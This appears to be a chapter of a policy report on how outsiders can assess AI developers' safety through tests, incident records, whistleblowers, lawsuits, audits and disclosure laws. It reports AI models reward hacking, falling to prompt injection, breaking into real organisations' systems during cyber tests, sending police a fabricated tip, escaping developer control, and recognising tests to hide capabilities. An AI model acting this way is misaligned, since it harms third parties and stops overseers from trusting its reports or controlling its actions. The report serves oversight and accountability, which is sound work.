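The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the institutes conclude only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

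Results like these go out of date quickly. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench by September. That score combines five attempts per flaw, and OpenAI warned that the model's prior exposure to old flaws may have inflated it. Moonshot has also replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro.

The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI found a widening gap between American and Chinese models while an independent index showed a steady one. It is reasonable to suspect an American agency that grades foreign competitors, but CAISI's later results don't fit a political agenda very well. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old American model, a smaller lag than it had found for DeepSeek, and Britain's institute has estimated that open models trail by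 four to seven months. Because CAISI published its methods and Z.ai released the weights, a Chinese laboratory could also repeat the public tests.

### Monitoring from China

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that monitors risks from both Chinese and Western models. Its announcement, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, says the first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and Concordia describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risk.

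Concordia argues that developers' own assessments are not standardised and nobody independent has verified them, while one-off tests by outsiders can't show whether risks are rising or falling. Its solution is to compare many developers' models repeatedly on the same platform. This works well for assessing companies that publish little about risk, since DeepSeek's models can appear beside OpenAI's whether or not DeepSeek has published a system card.

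A Chinese monitor like Concordia is also a useful check on an American one like CAISI. If both found that a DeepSeek model gave dangerous help with biology, national bias would be a poor explanation. But Concordia's first report came out before DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so it can't confirm or contradict CAISI's findings about those models.

### Test results and documentation

If documentation were a reliable guide to how models behave, the best-documented developers would do best in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish a lot, fit this pattern. According to Faisal, they made the seven models with the lowest reward-hacking rates. Moonshot and Z.ai also fit, since they publish little and their models have high rates.

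The tests support at most a loose link between what a company publishes and how its models behave, because they cover few developers and many of those are exceptions. Google DeepMind has a detailed safety framework and publishes model cards, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7, and raters have repeatedly criticised the documentation of Grok's developer. NVIDIA has also published a framework, but its Nemotron model had a 94.3% prompt-injection rate.

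Google DeepMind's models also differ from one another. Their reward-hacking rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Two Gemini 4 models have prompt-injection rates below 3%. Taken alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reward-hacking rate and Gemini 4 Argon's prompt-injection rate would give opposite impressions of the company, and neither is a good summary of how it manages risk.

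Documentation and test results can differ without either being wrong. Google DeepMind's framework covers severe risks, and a company could follow such a framework while selling a model that takes improper shortcuts on office tasks. A high reward-hacking rate contradicts a document only if the company claimed to have fixed the problem. Tests can check a document more directly when it makes a specific claim, as CAISI's tests did with DeepSeek's comparison of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4.

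### What outside tests miss

Outsiders can test only the models a company has released, which may not include its most dangerous one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of cyber abilities. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* recounts that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks. No test through the public interface would have covered the unreleased model or the reduced refusals. If something similar happened inside DeepSeek or xAI, the public would probably learn of it only if the company or a victim disclosed it.

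Tests of a model also can't show how well a company protects the model's weights from theft. This matters less if the weights are already public, but a company that releases weights may also have a stronger, unreleased model. Tests don't show how the company decides on a release either. CAISI could establish that GLM-5.2 helps to build cyberattacks, but not whether anyone at Z.ai had known this or had the authority to delay the release because of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many such details are legitimately confidential, so outsiders need secure access to non-public information to check them.

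Testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities even after it is released. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends. A tester who didn't know about the instruction would have underrated the model. Better tools, more computing power or some fine-tuning can make a much bigger difference, and the developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model.

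Safeguards also make closed models harder to test. In an ordinary test, a model may refuse a task that a determined attacker could get it to do. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of American models, it used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary users can't switch them off. Testers can remove refusals from an open-weight model themselves, but CAISI chose not to test any version of GLM-5.2 altered in this way. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

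Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often or hide an ability, and either would make it look safer than it is. The Indian Express reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities as risks. It also cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents had deceived users and concealed failures in tests.

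Gray Swan's scenarios resemble ordinary work, which may reduce this problem. A low reward-hacking rate is still ambiguous, because the model may have learned either not to cheat or to recognize scenarios designed to elicit cheating. For open-weight models, researchers can examine the model's internals for signs that it has detected a test and try to suppress them, but these methods are imperfect.

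### Whether a good result can clear a silent company

A test that finds a dangerous capability is usually more informative than one that doesn't. K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can complete the simulated network attack. If its true chance of success is 10% per attempt, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten. The institutes would then have reported that K3 never finished, and a reader might have concluded that it couldn't.

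Likewise, a bad test result is stronger evidence about a company's practices than a good one. Suppose that half of all silent companies have adequate practices, and that a test produces a bad result for 5% of them and 40% of the rest, since many poorly managed companies have models that happen to pass. A bad result then lowers the chance that a company is adequate from 50% to 11%, while a good result raises it only to 61%.

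These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 5%. Google DeepMind's reward-hacking results suggest that well-documented companies can also do badly on some tests. If 30% of adequate companies got a bad result, a company with a bad result would have a 43% chance of being adequate, and the test would be only weak evidence against it. A bad result is the strongest evidence against a company when a competent developer would have found the problem before release and treated it as serious.

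For example, Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI then found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks and readily built them. Either Z.ai had not run such tests, or it had run them and released the weights without telling users the results. Z.ai could have had a good argument for releasing the model anyway, since defenders use these abilities too, but it left others to discover the danger when no one could recall the weights.

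A good test result can still correct a specific suspicion. GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks is evidence about its security, even though Z.ai had said nothing about it. The best result for a silent company would be that its open-weight model couldn't help with a biological weapon even after skilled testers had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it for the purpose. That would be good evidence that this model posed little danger of that kind, but it would not show that the company had checked before releasing it or would check the next one.

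## Evidence from inside companies

Tests of a released model don't reveal what its developer knew or decided, so evidence about that has to come from inside the company. Some gets out without the company choosing to publish it, through an incident that affects someone else, an employee who speaks out, a lawsuit, or an auditor with access. Much of what has come out this way since 2025 concerns companies that already publish a lot.

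### Incident records

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the Philadelphia police an anonymous tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the police web page described no suspect. A filter flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

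Anthropic reported this case in October, along with others it had not disclosed before. In one of the others, Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. A system card with the usual test results would not have revealed these cases. The police had the tip for ten weeks but couldn't have connected it to Anthropic, because the name and contact fields were blank.

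The public learned about these cases because Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic began the search in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. By the end of that month, it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

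If each incident took up a single run, the rate is about one incident per 47,000 runs. A company with the same underlying rate that checked only 5,000 runs would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. A company that checked no runs would have no incidents to report, however many had occurred.

An incident record therefore reflects both how often a company's models misbehave and how hard the company looks for misbehavior. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have broken into places they shouldn't have, and all three companies publish safety frameworks. If DeepSeek or Z.ai has reported nothing similar, its models may have behaved better, but it is at least as likely that nobody has read the transcripts.

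Suppose two developers each have 80 incidents in a year. One checks every run and reports all 80, while the other checks a twentieth of its runs and reports the four it finds. A rater who deducts points for each known incident will give the more careful company the lower score. Raters could partly correct for this if companies also published how many runs they checked and what they looked for.

A company that reports on itself also chooses how to describe what happened. Anthropic rated the impact of the October cases as minimal. It kept most of the affected organisations anonymous, some at their own request, so outsiders can't ask them whether they agree. The Philadelphia police published their own account and took a more serious view. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials now require AI companies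 to notify affected parties. This should help, but only with incidents the companies notice.

### Employees who speak out

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on its tools for post-training research. In June 2026 he sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

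Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* summarises Kim's allegations. Kim says that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one. He also says that Ba tried to misrepresent metrics for Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit that EU rules required. Kim says Ba dismissed him in mid-September 2025, just before he was due to present his safety findings to the team.

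xAI had published its Risk Management Framework only the month before. SaferAI scored that framework level with Anthropic's on analysing and evaluating risk. If Kim is right, xAI was at that moment getting rid of an engineer for analysing its risks, which nobody could have learned from the framework.

Kim has not proved any of this, and he is seeking damages, which gives him a reason to portray the company badly. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, with which it has merged, had commented when Financial Express published its article. But two other former employees gave The Verge a similar account in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One of them said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company."

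The sources disagree about Elon Musk's role. The Verge's source said that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Kim says that Musk had ordered proper safety processes and that Ba ignored the order. Both say that xAI did little safety work before releases, and that claim deserves more confidence than either version of who was to blame.

"Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration, since Kim says he was re-evaluating Grok for political bias and discrimination. His account, which comes from a critic of the company, slightly corrects the Future of Life Institute's finding of "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer also testified at a New York City Council hearing in October about Grok's risks and his own dismissal. The engineer was probably Kim, so he shouldn't be counted as another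 witness.

People who speak out have often fallen out with their employer, and they must be able to bear the consequences. The law may protect them less than it appears to. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed the group of employees it protects.

### What comes out in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, NPR reports.

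Anthropic decided what to put in its October report and when to release it, but OpenAI did not have that choice about the figure of 80. Fifteen states had demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, and Bonta's office served it with an investigative subpoena in October. A company can ignore a rater's questionnaire and lose a few points, but ignoring a subpoena is much riskier. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask for the records behind the number and question the staff who compiled it.

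So far the public knows little about what the 80 cases involved. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company reported the cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

A subpoena can force a company to hand over the records it has, but it can't produce records of things the company never monitored. OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, so the actual number of cases could well be higher than its count. Bonta writes that the "true extent" of the company's violations is unknown, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

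OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It has a point, because Bonta drew partly on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and a company that had investigated less would have given him less to use. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to investigate. But the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, OpenAI was not a good example of openness.

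Private lawsuits can also reveal internal evidence. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations wrote to Bonta in May, during the Musk v. Altman trial, about new evidence of potential governance failures at OpenAI. The coalition was already campaigning against the company's restructuring, so it isn't a neutral judge of that evidence. Its complaint was about OpenAI's charitable mission rather than its safety tests. Trial documents cover what the parties dispute, which will rarely include whether a company tested if its models could help with biological weapons.

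A lawsuit also usually needs a visible harm and a defendant within the court's reach. California would find it much harder to get testing records from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

### How an audit could replace publication

An auditor can examine a company's practices before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI gave METR access, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in how the company monitored its internal AI agents. Outsiders could not have found these gaps themselves.

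Anthropic has also given METR inside access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company published METR's independent review alongside it. In September 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, for METR to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic staff may share confidential information with it.

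*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making such access routine. An auditor would check a company's safety and security claims against private evidence, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The public would get the auditor's conclusion and the reasons for it, with sensitive details removed. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to try to break into their systems.

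An audit could answer some questions about a company that publishes almost nothing. For example, an auditor could read Mistral's test logs for Large 4, interview whoever approved the release, and report whether Mistral had set a limit in advance and whether the model stayed within it. Mistral would not have to publish the logs or the limit.

Confidential audits could also make silence more informative. In the earlier example of four companies with practices of quality 1 to 4, a disclosure cost of 0.75 could keep Companies 1 and 2 silent. If a confidential audit reduced that cost to 0.25, Company 2 would get 1.75 from accepting the audit and 1.5 from staying silent alongside Company 1. Only Company 1 would then stay silent, and the audience would be right to assume the worst about it. In practice, an audit also takes staff time and carries some risk of a leak.

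### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. A high level does not mean that a company's safeguards are good, because an auditor could in principle be highly confident that they are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
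| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Also test logs, records of decisions, and staff from several teams | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, weaknesses common to the whole industry |
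| 4. Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Little, if the methods work, since the aim is to rule out major deception |

The paper, published in January 2026, treats METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first audits at level 1. It recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, but suggests they might become feasible during 2027 if companies and funders invest quickly.

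The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for judging a company that outsiders don't trust. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. If an xAI manager misrepresented a model's metrics, as Kim alleges, a level 1 auditor might have repeated the false figures. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

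Even an accurate audit can mislead if it covers the wrong thing. A company may have many versions of its models, including unreleased ones and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit of ChatGPT alone, for instance, could have been entirely favourable and still missed the internal testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. It also recommends that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change.

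The auditor's independence is a harder problem. The paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that get most of their income from a few large clients. There are perhaps twenty frontier developers in the world, so a specialist AI auditor could hardly avoid depending on a few of them. According to the paper, auditors would also let companies fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but it makes published audits look better than the auditors' first findings. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI helped write the paper, and organisations like theirs would probably get more work if companies adopted its proposals.

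### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. From January 2029, one of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), requires anyone selling or conducting a "covered" audit in California to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary review of some other question may fall outside the rules.

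A registered auditor may not have a financial or business relationship with the company that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, apart from reasonable payment for the audit. It may not assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Individual auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that restriction. An auditor hoping to be hired later may still be reluctant to write a harsh report.

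The auditor must report the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. The auditor must also report whether the company has followed its own internal safety standards, as far as the audit covers them. Ratings based on documents cannot establish whether a company has followed its standards. The auditor must list anything within the scope that was not assessed and any important gaps in access, so a company that withholds much of the evidence cannot receive a report that looks complete.

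However, the auditor only has to give this report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Companies could keep bad results private, in which case outsiders would see mainly the favourable ones. Outsiders should therefore treat a published audit with some of the scepticism that Milgrom recommends towards a salesman who chooses which data to show.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The agency will designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on their conclusions. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but not on the companies they have audited. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version would have created a state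 commission to write safety standards, some of them well above the legal minimum. The final law instead has the agency identify existing standards and set the criteria for designation.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. A company that does undergo one gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it over harm from its AI, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear.

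Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and open the register that year. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether such organisations could work on site at frontier developers and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Stationing auditors inside companies would provide far more evidence than the two laws do, particularly if the companies could not refuse them.

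### Who lets auditors in

The main limit of auditing is that companies that publish little seldom grant access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found at the end of 2025 that outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. METR has since obtained access to OpenAI and Anthropic, but both were already among the best-documented companies. Z.ai says it commissioned no outside tests before its release. Mistral's outside testers had access to a model, which is much less than access to the company's records and staff.

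California's legal benefit is unlikely to change this for DeepSeek or Z.ai, which have less reason than OpenAI to fear a Californian court. A large customer might have more influence if it refused to buy from developers that hadn't been audited. As long as hardly any developers accept full audits, refusing one is only weak evidence of bad practices. A refusal would be much stronger evidence if most of the company's competitors had passed an audit.

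## Laws that require companies to publish

Companies can decline audits and questionnaires, but they have much less choice under a disclosure law. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union also has rules. The main duties apply only to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so some of the companies that publish least may be exempt from them.

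### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

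Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The required items are basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, and none of them concerns danger.

Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A company can publish all the required information in a system card.

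A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

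According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a standard for how well they must do so. This is close to a "comply or explain" rule, under which a company must either follow a practice or state publicly that it doesn't, and why. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluation by stating that it uses no outside evaluators. Even that statement would be useful, since the public documents of Mistral and DeepSeek don't make clear whether they use any.

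Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these reports through California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary that may show how many incidents occurred but won't name the companies involved.

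Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish, makes a false statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they have duties too.

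Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Another change made assessments of internal use confidential. The public would have gained a lot from disclosure on this subject, since the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test.

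The bill's sponsors also had to accept a narrower definition of an incident. Loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to elicit it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of tougher regulation want a lower threshold that would cover such break-ins.

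### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 divide companies into the same two groups as California's law and repeat most of its publication duties. The table compares them with the EU AI Act and its code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
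|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for some duties, January 2028 for most | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers above 10^25 operations, or whose models the EU AI Office designates |
| Published | Framework and risk summaries for each release | Same, plus a state list of developers that have registered | Same as California, plus summaries of annual audits | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, in some cases |
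| Regulator only | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Full audit reports; incidents within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Audit reports "appropriately redacted" | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
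| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York will be the first of the three states to reveal which companies accept that its law applies to them. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a large frontier developer must file a statement of its identity and ownership every two years to operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish the list of filers. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, which is trivial for a business of this size, but a missing name will be easy to notice. The office can also require companies to publish more, so New York could standardise disclosures without passing another law.

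Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large developers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says developers must publish the audit reports in summarised and redacted form. Because they must publish every year, they can't show outsiders only their favourable audits, which California's auditor laws would allow. But the audits don't start until 2028, and lawyers disagree about when some of the other duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the whistleblower rules begin in 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says 2028.

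The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

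The EU's rules give the public less information than California's do. The EU code requires developers to publish their frameworks only under certain conditions, although CSIS lists publication among the duties that all the regimes share. Signatories give the EU AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore comply fully in Europe without publishing anything that an outside rater could score.

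### Whether Washington will override the states

A federal law could pre-empt SB 53, and the Trump administration wants one that would. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to sue states and raised the prospect of withholding federal funds. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, and Congress had already dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

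A federal override of state AI laws looks less likely than it did a year ago. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, from December 2026, says that pre-emption was "basically off the table" in the current session of Congress and that a court challenge was the bigger danger. Wiblin is campaigning for stronger state rules, but other evidence also suggests that an override is less likely. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. A federal law may eventually replace the state laws without being weaker.

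### China's rules

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot answer first to Chinese regulators. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not the assessments.

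The assessments mostly cover content. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The main risks covered are banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. Registration is therefore some evidence that DeepSeek tests its chatbot's answers, but not that it tests for severe risks.

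These duties depend on whether the public can use a service, regardless of how capable the model is, so they cover a weak public chatbot but not a much stronger model that a company uses only internally. California's law instead applies only to strong models and requires an assessment summary for them even before release.

### Which silent developers the laws reach

An outsider often can't tell whether SB 53 applies to a developer, because that depends on how much computing power the company used. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations by multiplying the model's active parameters by the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then multiplying by six. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this rule, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which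 is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

DeepSeek's newer models are probably above that figure, but they could have used many times as much computing power and still been below California's threshold. Outsiders can't estimate the computing power used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 because the company hasn't disclosed the size of its training data. By withholding such details, a company can hide whether the law requires it to publish more.

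The table gives each developer's most likely position. The public record is as of June 2026, except for Moonshot, which METR last checked in December 2025.

| Developer | US state laws | EU AI Act | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Full duties | Strictest tier | Published August 2025 |
| Meta | Full duties if a model exceeds 10^26 operations | Strictest tier | Updated April 2026 |
| Mistral | Probably outside | Strictest tier if Large 4 poses systemic risk | None public |
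| Alibaba | Full duties if a model exceeds 10^26 operations | Depends on computing power | None public |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot | Probably outside | Depends on computing power | None public |

xAI is the clearest case. Epoch puts Grok 3 and Grok 4 above the threshold, and xAI's merger with SpaceX means that its affiliates' revenue is far above $500 million. The framework that the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 predates the law, and reviewers complained that it doesn't specify who decides on a release. SB 53 requires a description of the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk before deployment. If xAI still relies on that document, it may have a legal problem as well as a low grade. In Europe, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code.

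xAI does share more with the US government than its public documents suggest. CSIS reports that it has agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate its models before release. The agreement alone doesn't show what CAISI has tested or found.

In 2024, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which put the model in the EU's strictest tier but below the American threshold. Its later models may well have crossed the American threshold too. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it must show the regulator that it complies in some other way. Meta's own framework provides for telling authorities about internal use "as appropriate". If SB 53 applies, Meta no longer has that discretion in California.

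Among developers that publish little about risk, Mistral is the one European law should affect most. It signed the code, and the Act allows much larger fines than the American laws do. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million. But Large 4 may not count as posing systemic risk, and the AI Office could keep Mistral's filings private. If Mistral trained a model using more than 10^26 operations while its revenue was under $500 million, California would require only the short report, which doesn't include a risk assessment.

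The state laws can apply to the Chinese companies because, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains, they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. SB 53 also treats releasing weights for others to copy or modify as deployment. Alibaba's revenue is well over $500 million, so one large enough Qwen model would bring it under the full set of duties, though California would struggle to enforce them in Hangzhou.

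Outsiders can't check what each company has filed confidentially. The public record looks the same whether xAI has sent California every quarterly summary or none.

### The first year of SB 53

The companies that already published the most have produced most of the new documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet all three states' requirements, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their existing frameworks in April 2026, though they might have done so without the laws.

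CSIS treats SB 53 as covering only xAI and OpenAI, because those two companies trained all three models that Epoch lists. This is almost certainly too narrow. Epoch can list only models for which it has an estimate, and Anthropic plainly decided that it needed to comply. CSIS also says the law starts in 2027 rather than 2026, the correct year, and overlooks the basic duties of frontier developers with lower revenue.

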